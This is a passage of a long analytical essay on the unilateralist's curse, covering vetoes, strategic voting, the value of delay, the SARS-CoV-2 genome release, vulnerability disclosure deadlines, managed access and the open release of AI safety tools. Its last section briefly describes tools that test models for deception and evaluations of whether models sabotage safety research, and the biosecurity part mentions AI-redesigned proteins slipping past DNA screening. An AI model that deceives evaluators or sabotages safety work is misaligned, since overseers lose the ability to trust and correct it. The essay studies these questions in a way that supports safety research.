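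A value of 0.9 is plausible. It would hold if half of the rivals had found the error-reporting method and one in five of those who approved of publishing it would have actually published it. In Kopányi-Peuker's larger groups, about 80% of people did not provide a good that they knew was worth having.

The same reasoning lowers the best threshold in the original model, which was 1 for four actors. If each actor had the time and money to act on a favourable estimate only one time in ten, the others' inaction would be very weak evidence that their estimates were unfavourable, and the best threshold would be about 0.1. The laboratory with three rivals and an estimate of 0.9, which had to hold back under a neutral prior, could then publish.

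Bystanders often mistake silence for refusal, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Each person sees that nobody else is helping and concludes that no help is needed. In the same way, five laboratories could each approve of a publication, yet each take the other four's inaction as a warning against it.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because outsiders may not know that someone considered an action and decided against it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he at first decided to tell nobody because he thought the discovery threatened mankind, and that other physicists may have done the same. Anyone else who made the discovery would have seen only that nobody had published it. A laboratory that judged a line of research too dangerous to begin would also publish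 nothing about it.

### Asking the silent

One objection is that actors who want to go ahead can always tell themselves that the others' silence is uninformed. They choose the value of s, and raising it from 20% to 80% raises the odds in the table from 1.2 to 21. Even people with nothing to justify are poor judges of what others will do. Hillenbrand and colleagues paid workers for accurate guesses, yet those in teams of 30 and 300 estimated about a 70% chance that somebody else would volunteer, when the actual chance was close to 100%.

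The supporter should therefore ask the silent actors for their views when asking is easy. The value of asking depends on how large the possible harm is relative to the benefit. Suppose that a good step has a benefit of 1, that s is 0.9, and that all four silent actors would give honest verdicts that are each 80% accurate. If the possible harm equals the benefit, hearing them raises the expected value of the decision by only about 0.01, from 0.93, because one approval cancels one refusal and only four refusals would stop the step. If the possible harm is twenty times the benefit, hearing them raises the expected value from 0.27 to 0.82. A team about to release a small tool can reasonably skip the question, but a team about to release something with a small chance of doing great damage should ask unless asking would itself cause harm or a long delay.

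Without revealing its method, the laboratory could ask its rivals whether they have ever assessed a technique that makes models report their own errors, and whether they decided against publishing it. If a rival answered yes to both, that would show it had made an informed decision not to publish. Its reasons might be more useful than the decision itself, since they could point to a danger that the laboratory had missed.

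The laboratory could also announce what kind of result it plans to publish and invite objections by a certain date. Silence would then be some evidence that the step is good, because actors who disapprove would have a reason to speak. If half of those who judged the step harmful would object, and those who approved would say nothing, an actor's silence would be one and a half times as likely when the step is good as when it is bad. This holds only for rivals who read the notice and think it through, so the laboratory would have to check that they had.

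## Too much restraint when anyone can veto or everyone overcorrects

A laboratory that announces its plans and invites objections could weigh each objection as evidence, or it could promise to publish only if nobody objects. That promise would give every rival a veto. A group in which anyone can block an action tends to do too little, for the same reason that a group in which anyone can act alone tends to do too much.

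### When anyone can block

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, agrees to release the god Baldr if everything weeps for him. Everything does except the giantess Þökk, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Similarly, one absent actor can spoil a rehearsal, and one signatory can block a treaty that all of them must ratify.

Under such a rule, a step goes ahead only if even the lowest estimate of its value is positive. If errors are as likely to be too high as too low, an actor approves a good step with probability F(V), and the probability that at least one of N actors blocks it is

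1 − F(V)^N

This is the earlier formula for a harmful step going ahead, with V in place of −V, so Bostrom and colleagues call the two situations formally equivalent, "with merely the sign reversed." It is also why five actors under strict deference lose 58% of steps with V = +1.

The paper's main political example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto any resolution that isn't procedural. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. National interest explains some of these vetoes, and the curse doesn't apply to those. But governments also defend vetoes as serving the common good, as the United States did in 2011 when it argued that a resolution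 condemning Israeli settlements would impede peace talks. Even if every such defence were sincere, the Council would pass too few good resolutions, because the most pessimistic of the five governments would decide each time.

A team that asks ten people for comments on a plan and hears one strong objection may feel irresponsible going ahead, even if the other nine approve. If the team always gives way to such objections, each of the ten has a veto, though no formal rule grants one.

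### The doubtful reviewer

In arguments about publication, people usually cite the unilateralist's curse to warn that an author might release something dangerous because of one mistaken judgment. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, points out that reviewers can be in the same position. If any member of a review board can stop a paper, a reviewer who stops one that the rest of the board thinks harmless is also acting alone on a fallible estimate.

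The same remedy also applies in reverse. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) notes in passing that when many actors could each block a project, they should raise their estimates of its benefit. Under the principle of conformity, a doubtful reviewer should therefore block less often.

In the original model with a neutral prior, four actors who can each publish a paper alone should do so only if they estimate its value above 1, so four reviewers who can each block it should do so only if their estimate is below −1. If they block whenever their estimate is negative, they stop a good paper (V = +1) half the time. With the corrected threshold, they stop it 9% of the time, but they let a harmful paper (V = −1) through about 6% of the time, when before they almost never did.

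A reviewer can reach a similar conclusion by noticing that a veto changes the outcome only if all the other reviewers approve. Suppose a board has five members who are each right 80% of the time, and half of the papers it sees are good. Four approvals multiply the odds that the paper is good by 256, and the reviewer's own doubt divides them by 4, which leaves odds of 64 to 1. The reviewer should block the paper only if a bad paper would do more than 64 times as much harm as a good paper would do good.

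That conclusion depends on the reviewer being no better informed than the others. Suppose a specialist who is right 99% of the time disagrees with four other board members who are each right 80% of the time. The odds are then only about 2.6 to 1 against the specialist being right, so the specialist should block any paper whose possible harm is more than about 2.6 times its benefit. A veto therefore makes much more sense for the one biologist on a panel of software engineers than for each of five people with the same training. Four approvals are also weaker evidence when they come from colleagues who all want their laboratory to publish than when they are independent.

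Sometimes the reviewer's laboratory also has rivals who could publish the same result. The veto then matters only if all the reviewer's colleagues approve and all the rivals hold back. The colleagues' approval is evidence for publishing and the rivals' restraint is evidence against it, but one is usually stronger than the other. If each rival would probably have stayed silent anyway, as in the earlier case where nine in ten approving actors do nothing, four silent rivals lower the odds that the paper is beneficial only from 64 to 1 to about 50 to 1. If all four have assessed the result and refused to publish it, the odds fall to 1 to 4, and the reviewer should block the paper unless its benefit would be more than four times its harm.

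### Voting, and ways round a veto

These problems are no reason to give up on review, because reviewers can vote instead of each holding a veto, and voting keeps most of the protection. In the five-actor model, a majority vote stops nearly as many harmful papers as individual vetoes do, and lets through more than twice as many good ones.

Davis suggests that the scores readers give to posts on an online forum can serve a similar purpose after publication. If one user mistakenly thinks it's a good idea to post somebody's home address, other users can vote the post down until few people see it. This relies on readers voting posts down for being dangerous, which readers of many forums don't do. It also works only for harms that spread slowly. Downvotes don't help once a stalker has read the address, and a vote on a dangerous technical result has to happen before the result is published.

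A veto also does less damage when others can work around it. A Security Council veto denies a military operation the Council's approval, but a coalition can often go ahead without that approval. An author rejected by one journal can submit to another.

Suppose that five laboratories have all found the method that makes a model report its own mistakes, and that each has a board of five reviewers, any of whom can veto its use. If the method has V = +1, a given board approves it 42% of the time, but at least one of the five boards approves it 94% of the time. If it has V = −1, at least one board approves it only 0.05% of the time. Here, giving each reviewer a veto while letting each laboratory act without the others' approval produces better results than either arrangement would alone.

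These figures assume that all 25 reviewers judge independently and that every laboratory has the result and is willing to publish it. If only one laboratory has found the method, its board's veto is final, and good work is published 42% of the time. A veto is also final for any study of a company's own unreleased model, since nobody outside the company can repeat it. Reviewers therefore need to be most sparing with vetoes when the work is hardest to duplicate, unless it is also unusually dangerous.

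### "If my choice matters, everyone else must have refused"

The doubtful reviewer who trusted four approvals assumed that the colleagues had voted according to their own judgment. But they may have followed the same reasoning and approved despite their own doubts, in which case their approvals would be very weak evidence.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies this problem in juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote guilty. A juror with doubts can therefore assume that the others have voted guilty, infer that the defendant probably is guilty, and vote to convict. The paper shows that when jurors reason this way, the unanimity rule, which is meant to protect the innocent, can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and that a larger jury may convict an innocent defendant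 more often.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies their analysis to actors who can each publish alone, and the same reasoning leads them to stay silent. The essay borrows its example from the 2016 article, in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a variant that spreads through the air. Publishing could help people developing defences or people who want a weapon. The scientists all want the same outcome, and each has an impression of whether publishing would be good.

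Suppose that there are n scientists, that good and bad papers are equally likely beforehand, and that each impression is right with probability p. If everyone simply follows their own impression, one scientist's decision to publish matters only if the other n − 1 impressions are all unfavourable. One of these cancels the scientist's own favourable impression, and n − 2 remain. The probability that the paper is good is then

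1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2))

Suppose five scientists start from even odds on whether speaking out is good, and each forms an independent impression that is right 75% of the time. If only one favors speaking out, the chance that this scientist is right is 1 in 28. With 15 scientists, it is less than one in a million, so the scientist should stay silent.

But if everyone reasons this way, no one can learn anything from the others' silence, so the scientist's own favourable impression is again a good reason to publish, and the argument is back where it started.

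### Fifteen actors

The essay's way out, mentioned earlier, is for actors to publish on only some of their favourable impressions. Let r be the probability of doing so, and suppose that actors with unfavourable impressions never publish. An actor stays silent with probability 1 − pr if the paper is good and 1 − (1 − p)r if it is bad. As in the volunteer's dilemma, an actor who leaves the choice to chance must expect to do equally well either way. If actors want the paper published whenever it is more likely good than bad (a threshold of 50%), then for 15 actors with 75% accuracy this requires

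3 × [(1 − 0.75r) / (1 − 0.25r)]^14 = 1

The 3 represents the evidence from the actor's own impression, and the bracketed term represents the evidence from the silence of each of the other 14 actors. The solution is r = 0.145. The table compares this equilibrium with other ways the 15 actors could decide.

| How the 15 actors decide | Good paper goes unpublished | Bad paper is published | Average error rate |
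|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own impression | Almost never | 99% | 49% |
| All stay silent | Always | Never | 50% |
| Each publishes on 14.5% of favourable impressions | 18% | 43% | 30% |
| One actor, chosen in advance, decides | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A majority decides | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Careful reasoning removes much of the naive actors' error, but the group still does worse than any one of its members would do alone. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2012) proves that the best strategy identical actors can share is always an equilibrium, and adds that they might do better if they could take on different roles. The simplest way to do that is to choose one actor to decide, which requires only a rule that everybody knows, with no discussion of the paper. Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of letting the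 tallest person decide.

Adding more actors doesn't help, because they have no way to combine their judgments. As their number grows without limit, the two equilibrium error rates approach about 19% and 42%.

The 50% threshold suits a paper whose possible harm equals its possible benefit. If the harm is larger, so that actors want to be 70% sure a paper is good before it comes out, each publishes on only 3.5% of favourable impressions. The group then publishes 12% of bad papers and only 33% of good ones. Once the threshold reaches 75%, which corresponds to harm three times the benefit, nobody ever publishes, because no single impression is reliable enough. A majority vote among the same 15 actors would still publish 98% of the good papers and fewer than 2% of the bad ones, so in cases like this, actors who reason correctly but never confer lose almost all the benefit they could have gained.

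Individuals also have little reason to settle on the right amount of caution. Armstrong's 2012 report shows that when the best strategy involves chance, one actor can change how often it acts without affecting the expected result. If the other 14 actors each publish on 14.5% of favourable impressions, the fifteenth can publish on all of its own or none and do no worse on average. But if all 15 become more cautious and publish on only 5%, good papers go unpublished 56% of the time.

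### Correcting for mistakes that others no longer make

Overcorrection is also a risk in the original model, where estimates vary by degree. The threshold of 1 for four actors assumes that all four use it. Suppose a laboratory has read about the curse and assumes its three rivals are naive. It believes that any of them would have published on even a slightly favourable estimate, so it treats their inaction as three negative estimates. Repeating the paper's calculation on that assumption gives a threshold of about 2.5.

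The laboratory is right to be so strict if its rivals really are naive, but they may have read the same article and become just as strict. When all four laboratories use a threshold of 2.5, each correcting for recklessness that the others don't show, they miss a good step with V = +1 about three-quarters of the time, compared with 6% when they all use a threshold of 1.

So a laboratory deciding how cautious to be needs to know both how many rivals it has and how cautious they already are. It may be fair to assume that start-ups racing to announce results will publish naively. That is a poor assumption about safety teams that discuss the unilateralist's curse with one another, and such a team might help by telling the others what standard it applies.

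Some groups can ignore the problem because their members have good reason to follow their own impressions. Suppose three actors are deciding whether to publish a paper, and each is right 60% of the time about whether it is good. If only one has a favourable impression, the paper still has a 40% chance of being good. If a good paper would do nine times as much good as a bad one would do harm, publishing is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 10%, so the actor should publish even though the paper is more likely to be harmful than good.

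### How people vote under unanimity

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can reason this way, since it takes a lot of mental calculation. The essay cites a jury experiment as grounds for more hope. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) put people on mock juries of three or six and gave each juror private evidence about the defendant's guilt. Some juries needed a majority to convict and others had to be unanimous. Some could deliberate before voting.

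Under unanimity, a large fraction of jurors voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed towards innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts. But unanimous juries convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority juries did, while the theory predicts that they should have convicted more in this experiment. Guarnaschelli and colleagues can explain both results with a model in which people sometimes make mistakes, but make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. When conviction takes every vote, one juror's mistaken vote to acquit is enough to prevent it.

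*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, a later experiment with larger juries and a stricter standard of proof, is also part of a body of work in which people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts, so they seem to make only part of the correction. If reviewers behave like these jurors, some will approve papers they privately doubt, but the board will still stop more harmful papers than a majority vote would. Outsiders then shouldn't assume that a unanimous approval or a single veto directly reflects what the reviewers think.

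The jurors in these models also have fewer options than most reviewers do. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds either limited communication between jurors or the possibility of a mistrial, in which a jury that can't agree gives no verdict. Under fairly general conditions, either change makes honest voting an equilibrium, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. A review board could copy both features by having members compare their reasons before voting and by sending a disputed paper to a second board instead of rejecting it.

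That defence of unanimity works best when jurors want the same outcome and discussion brings out what each of them knows. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people often still disagree about a project's value after a thorough briefing and a joint discussion. If a second board is also split and its rules let one member block the paper permanently, the most pessimistic reviewer still decides. The laboratory can avoid this by agreeing in advance that a paper still in dispute after a second review goes to a majority vote.

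## When delay is the costlier error

A second review or a vote takes time, which the model of the curse leaves out. In practice, a delay can bring information that prevents an error of commission, or it can last so long that it becomes an error of omission, even though nobody decided against acting.

### The value of waiting

The standard argument for delay comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. The owners can preserve it this year and still develop it next year, but once they develop it, they can't bring the wilderness back. Preserving it therefore has extra value when the owners expect to know more by next year.

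Economists call this quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and the delay gives people a chance to learn.

Suppose that publishing the error-reporting method has a 60% chance of bringing a benefit of 1 and a 40% chance of doing harm of 1, and that the laboratory can't retract the method once it is out. Publishing today has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. But if six months of testing would show for certain whether publication is good, a laboratory that waits will publish only in the good case, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6. Publishing today would then be a mistake, even though it would do more good than harm on average.

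### How the argument reverses

The example assumes that the method will be just as useful in six months, and that no harm will occur if the laboratory keeps quiet. Both assumptions can fail. Let p be the probability that the step is good, with b and c as the benefit and harm. Let d be the share of the benefit that survives the delay, and r the probability that the harm comes about anyway, perhaps because a rival publishes the same method. Acting now is worth

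p·b − (1 − p)·c

and waiting until the truth is known is worth

p·d·b − (1 − p)·r·c

so acting first has the higher expected value when

p·b·(1 − d) > (1 − p)·c·(1 − r)

The left side is the expected benefit that the delay destroys, and the right side is the expected harm that it prevents.

| What happens during the delay | Publish now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.20 | 0.60 |
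| Half of the benefit disappears | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Three-quarters of the benefit disappears | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Half of the benefit disappears, and the harm has a 50% chance of coming anyway | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The benefit would shrink if developers deployed systems before the method could make them safer. Those systems might do damage as irreversible as publication, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine which error is worse. When several actors can each take the step, r is seldom zero, because one laboratory's decision to wait doesn't stop the others from acting.

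Waiting is also less valuable when it yields less information. If the tests gave the right answer only 80% of the time, the value of waiting in the top row would fall from 0.60 to 0.40. Publishing now would then be better if the delay destroyed more than about 42% of the benefit, compared with two-thirds if the tests were perfect. If nobody runs tests, there is no reason to wait. An actor who is only waiting for others to speak up may be in that position.

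Urgency does not always justify acting now, though. Suppose a step has a 90% chance of producing a benefit of 1 and a 10% chance of causing a harm of 20. Even if waiting would destroy the whole benefit, acting now is right only if any harm the step would cause has more than a 55% chance of happening anyway.

### The SARS-CoV-2 genome

In January 2020, at least four Chinese laboratories had the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and any of them could have published it. A Shanghai team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen published it first.

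The National Health Commission, China's top medical authority, issued the order against publishing. According to the Associated Press investigation *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (Los Angeles Times, 2020), a confidential notice forbade laboratories from publishing anything about the virus without permission. Officials later said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of an unknown pathogen, and to get consistent results by having four state laboratories identify it at the same time. Zhang has said he didn't know about the ban.

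Others had the information before he did. The genomics company Vision Medicals had pieced together most of the genome by 27 December and alerted officials in Wuhan. Two more commercial laboratories soon reached the same conclusion, and The Independent reports that none of the three dared to go public. Shi Zhengli's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the virus by 2 January, and two other government laboratories had by 5 January.

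The silence of six laboratories was weak evidence that publishing was a bad idea, because the state had forbidden it and the companies were afraid. Shi's team came closest to making an informed decision not to publish. According to Literary Hub's *How Virologists in China Worked to Warn the World About COVID-19*, the team held back because the first published genome of the related SARS virus, in 2003, had contained mistakes. That was a reason to wait for a check, but Shi had a complete and confirmed sequence by 6 January and still didn't release it.

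Zhang's team received its sample on the afternoon of 3 January and had the genome less than 40 hours later. In TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out*, he says that before releasing the genome he phoned the Wuhan hospital that had treated the patient, contacted the health ministry, and on 8 January told senior officials in Wuhan that the virus spread through the respiratory tract. He had also submitted the sequence on 5 January to GenBank, a public American database, but its staff can take days or weeks to process a submission. On 11 January, Zhang was on a plane about to take off when his collaborator Edward Holmes, of the University of Sydney, phoned to ask permission to post the genome. Zhang asked for a minute to think, then agreed.

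The sequence was useful almost at once. Ben Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, told Fortune (2020) that many laboratories could make diagnostic tests within a few days. Scientists in Thailand had already found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Moderna settled its vaccine's design on 13 January, two days after the release, and the first trial participant received a dose on 16 March, according to Gigafact.

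The Associated Press cites Chinese data showing that the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January. At a steady rate, it would have roughly tripled in the six days between Zhang's sequencing and the release. It is less clear how much time he saved, because a team led by George Gao, then head of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, had submitted sequences to GISAID, another database, on 9 January. The genome might therefore have come out soon without Zhang. But the state laboratories did not publish their sequences until 12 January, after his was public, and China did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

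The possible harms were small by comparison. The genome could in principle have helped somebody make the virus, but the virus was already spreading through a city of 11 million people. In the formula, r was close to 1. An error in the sequence might have produced some faulty tests, but other laboratories would have found and corrected it. The case therefore meets the condition for acting first even if Zhang saved only a few days.

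The team suffered for the release, though accounts differ on how much. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close* reports that on 12 January, the day after publication, Shanghai's health commission ordered the laboratory to close for "rectification" without giving a specific reason. It was unclear whether the order was a response to the release. Kang (2024), in *Chinese scientist who first published COVID sequence stages protest*, reports an earlier closure order on 6 January, a day after Zhang had warned the authorities in an internal notice. That order came before the release, so it can't have been a punishment for it. Zhang denied to TIME that the laboratory suffered a prolonged closure, and a colleague said it had screened more than 30,000 samples between late January and April.

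The later losses are less ambiguous. Zhang lost his post at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and the authorities barred him from working with some former partners. Holmes attributes these losses to the release of the genome. In 2024 the centre that housed Zhang's laboratory evicted his team, citing safety and renovation, and he slept outside the building in protest until he regained access. He also won international prizes, but nobody could have counted on those in advance. The prospect of such losses may be one reason so few of the many people who had the genome published it.

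### When later checks catch the mistakes

Zhang's release could be wrong without being disastrous, because other scientists would test it. Armstrong bases a general reply to the unilateralist's curse on this point. Suppose a researcher's computer search for malaria drugs finds a promising molecule but also flags possible side effects. Many rivals are running similar searches, so the curse applies. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on anyway, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to find side effects and dangers.

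He sees the same pattern in markets, where entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people rightly expect to fail. The curse is a fair warning for the individual entrepreneur, but it may not be a problem for society, since customers reject the bad ideas and keep the good ones.

In the earlier figures, when steps were usually good and large harm was rare, letting any one of five assessors act was worth −0.44 per step. If a later check caught nine in ten of the bad steps before they did damage and let the good ones through, the value would rise to 0.77, slightly above the 0.73 for a majority vote without such a check. A later check also weakens the argument for waiting, because the group keeps learning after it acts and can still stop.

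Armstrong doesn't offer this reassurance for the three areas where he thinks the curse matters most. Society prepares badly for small risks of extreme harm, or tail risks, because such disasters are rare and people forget them. He gives the example of experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When challenged by critics, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, which are tools for ordinary research problems. Data on extreme events is also scarce, so people must rely on theoretical models. Their estimates will differ widely, and wider disagreement makes the curse worse.

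Under-regulated fields lack the later check. In the 1920s governments had no effective way to detect and control pollution, so nothing stopped the inventor of leaded petrol from releasing it to the public. New technologies often have the same problem because they usually arrive before regulation does. Armstrong worries more here about large companies than small ones, because a large company can get a product to many people at once, and a popular product is hard to remove through regulation afterwards.

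He wrote in 2016 that future AI, though not the AI of that time, would fall into all three areas, and the models of 2026 are part of that future. His argument therefore supports acting alone in AI only where somebody can identify the later check and say what it would catch. Other developers will test a published training method before they use it, and those tests may well reveal that it doesn't work. But the tests won't protect anybody if the method makes models more capable than their developers can control.

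### Deadlines

Where no later check exists, people can sometimes create one, or limit how long others can delay a step. Computer security has long experience with this. A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software can tell everyone, which helps both users and attackers, or tell only the vendor and wait for a fix.

Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, explains why waiting for vendors to fix them failed. For more than a decade, its researchers had let vendors decide when to publish a flaw, which in effect let any vendor block publication by doing nothing. Many repairs took over six months and some never came, while attackers were finding many of the same flaws.

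The team therefore set a deadline. It gave the vendor the details privately and said it would publish them after 90 days, whether or not a fix was ready. The vendor could use that time to fix the flaw, but it could no longer block publication by staying silent. By July 2025 the team had applied this deadline to 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 before a fix was available to users. It made occasional exceptions, including allowing 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. For flaws that attackers were already using, it allowed only seven days.

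These figures show that the threat of publication made vendors work faster, but not how many users attackers harmed through the 95 unrepaired flaws. Project Zero argued that the number was small, because turning one of its reports into a working attack took skill and effort, and anyone who could do that could also find flaws without the reports.

AI has weakened both that argument and the case for long secrecy. In *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), Project Zero says that language models help attackers find and exploit flaws, and that several parties are now more likely to discover the same flaw. The team will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces, for the same reason, a cut from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January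 2027.

A simple calculation shows why rediscovery matters. If outsiders have a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw each day, they have about a 9% chance of finding it within 90 days. If the daily chance is 1%, they have about a 60% chance of finding it within 90 days and a 26% chance within 30. These daily rates are invented, but rediscovery does happen. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described two flaws in the programming language PHP that separate security teams had discovered independently.

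Filippo Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. He argues that embargoes matter much less now that attackers can ask their own language models about flaws. But attackers may not yet have found every flaw they could find. Valsorda himself says the hard part is now working out which of a model's many suspected flaws are real, and attackers could learn this from a detailed public report. In the PHP case, the maintainers and security companies used the embargo to prepare protections before they announced anything. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, likewise insists that the speed of AI doesn't remove the need for a process based on human trust.

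Project Zero chose to shorten its deadline in stages for similar reasons. A deadline works only if the people facing it can do something useful before it expires. Vendors warned that an abrupt change would expose flaws they could not repair in time. They might also neglect worse flaws that had no deadline, or decide they could never meet the new one and stop trying.

### Managed access

Besides setting a deadline for release, a laboratory can use managed access, which gives a tool, model or result to vetted users instead of to everyone or to no one. Suppose that vetted users account for 80% of the benefit of the error-reporting method, and that giving it only to them carries 10% of the possible harm. With the probabilities used above, managed access has an immediate expected value of 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44, compared with 0.20 for full publication. The laboratory can still publish the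 method to everyone later if testing goes well.

The best example comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous, such as the gene for a toxin. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the protein designer David Baker, found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often failed to recognise them. They brought a paper on the finding to a workshop that October. The Tech (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised them at the workshop not to distribute the paper.

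The researchers withheld the paper but worked with people across several sectors to strengthen the screening, as *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes. They privately warned the companies that needed to know, and the companies improved their software before the public heard about the problem. Two years later, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published an open account in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. It describes the weakness and the repair, but the most sensitive data and code are available only in tiers, to researchers who apply and pass a check of their identity and purpose.

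This arrangement avoided most of the usual harm from delay. The people who could fix the flaw were few and easy to identify, so they got nearly all of the benefit at once, and secrecy kept the details from those who might misuse them. By contrast, nobody could have listed in advance the laboratories that would need the coronavirus genome, and vetting them would have delayed the tests that made the genome valuable.

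The idea now extends to biological AI tools themselves. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, proposed a shared platform for managed access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since set up programmes for trusted users of their biology tools, as NTI's *Risky Business* notes. Developers have also released language models in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, or given security professionals early access to models that are good at finding software flaws.

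But someone has to decide who counts as a trusted user, and a gatekeeper who refuses too readily brings back the problems of the veto. Sharing secrets with a chosen group can also lead to leaks, slower repairs and inconsistent rules about who gets access. Project Zero has seen this happen, so it generally doesn't pass its reports to third parties. Each additional user makes a leak more likely, and a leak is as irreversible as publication.

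A deadline can limit some of this damage by widening access on a fixed date unless reviewers show why it should stay narrow. That suits a software flaw, which becomes much less dangerous once users have installed the repair. It suits the protein data less well, because even after some companies improve their screening, a customer can order from one that screens poorly or not at all. Restrictions on information like that may have to last until the remaining companies improve theirs too.

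## Releasing safety tools

Safety tools are software that helps people find or prevent dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Some test how a model behaves, interpretability tools show what goes on inside it, and filters detect harmful requests and answers. Builders have put many of these tools online for anyone to download, with no deadline or vetting process.

### Four releases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, published its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 under the permissive MIT licence. A researcher chooses a model and a set of tasks, and Inspect runs the tasks, scores the results and keeps a log so that another team can repeat the test. According to AISI, more than 240 people had contributed to the code by June 2026, and a companion project offers over 200 ready-made tests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do,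 has built a testing platform on Inspect, and other governments' institutions have also adopted Inspect.

Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, tests a model by using other models to put it in difficult situations. The user writes a short instruction on what to test. An "auditor" model turns this into a scenario, plays the people in it, and makes up the results whenever the tested model uses a tool such as a file editor. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception.

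Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people outside the company would see the results as neutral. AISI built on Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage. Other researchers have used only parts of Petri. For example, *Shallow Beliefs*, a 2026 paper on misbehaviour that models pick up from cheating in training, kept 101 of its 173 scenarios and 8 of its 38 scoring scales.

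In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for every layer of its open Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025). A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic. Anyone can download the tools. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, used them to build a public demonstration of safety-relevant features in the largest model.

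The fourth release, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), is a pair of language models that check text against a written policy. The user supplies the policy and the text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could use it to pick out posts about cheating. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and deploy the models. Discord, a chat platform, and ROOST, a non-profit that develops online safety tools, helped with early testing. OpenAI later added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, because many developers struggle to define what counts as harmful.

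### Cost, silence and withdrawal

In three of these cases, the builder had already made the tool, or something close to it, for its own use. AISI runs many of its evaluations on Inspect, Petri grew out of Anthropic's own auditing software, and OpenAI's filter is an open version of an internal system called Safety Reasoner. Releasing the tools therefore required only additional testing, documentation and support, which makes the volunteer's dilemma much less severe.

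Gemma Scope 2 was far more expensive. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the team as saying it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Google paid for this, while most of the benefit goes to outside researchers. But if any of the four tools does harm, most of it will fall on the people who rely on the tool and anyone hurt by the models they test or filter with it, rather than on the builder.

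None of the builders is known to have released a tool that another informed group had refused to release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a private framework similar to Inspect. Its post *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes the framework as a lightweight tool for the company's own needs, which suggests that it stayed private because it was too specialised to be worth sharing. Other developers had already released filters when OpenAI did. *AprielGuard* (2025) compares OpenAI's models with open filters such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, so OpenAI was not alone in judging release worthwhile. Some refusals could still be hidden, as Rotblat's was, but cost and narrow purpose are likelier reasons for keeping these tools private.

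Four well-known successes don't show that releases of this kind are usually good, because tools that failed or did harm are less likely to become well known. It helps to ask whether a tool makes models better at tasks unrelated to safety. Petri and Gemma Scope 2 have little such effect. Inspect is more dual-use because its ready-made tests cover coding and reasoning, and a developer could use the scores to guide work on capabilities. But large developers could already measure these skills, so Inspect probably added little to their progress.

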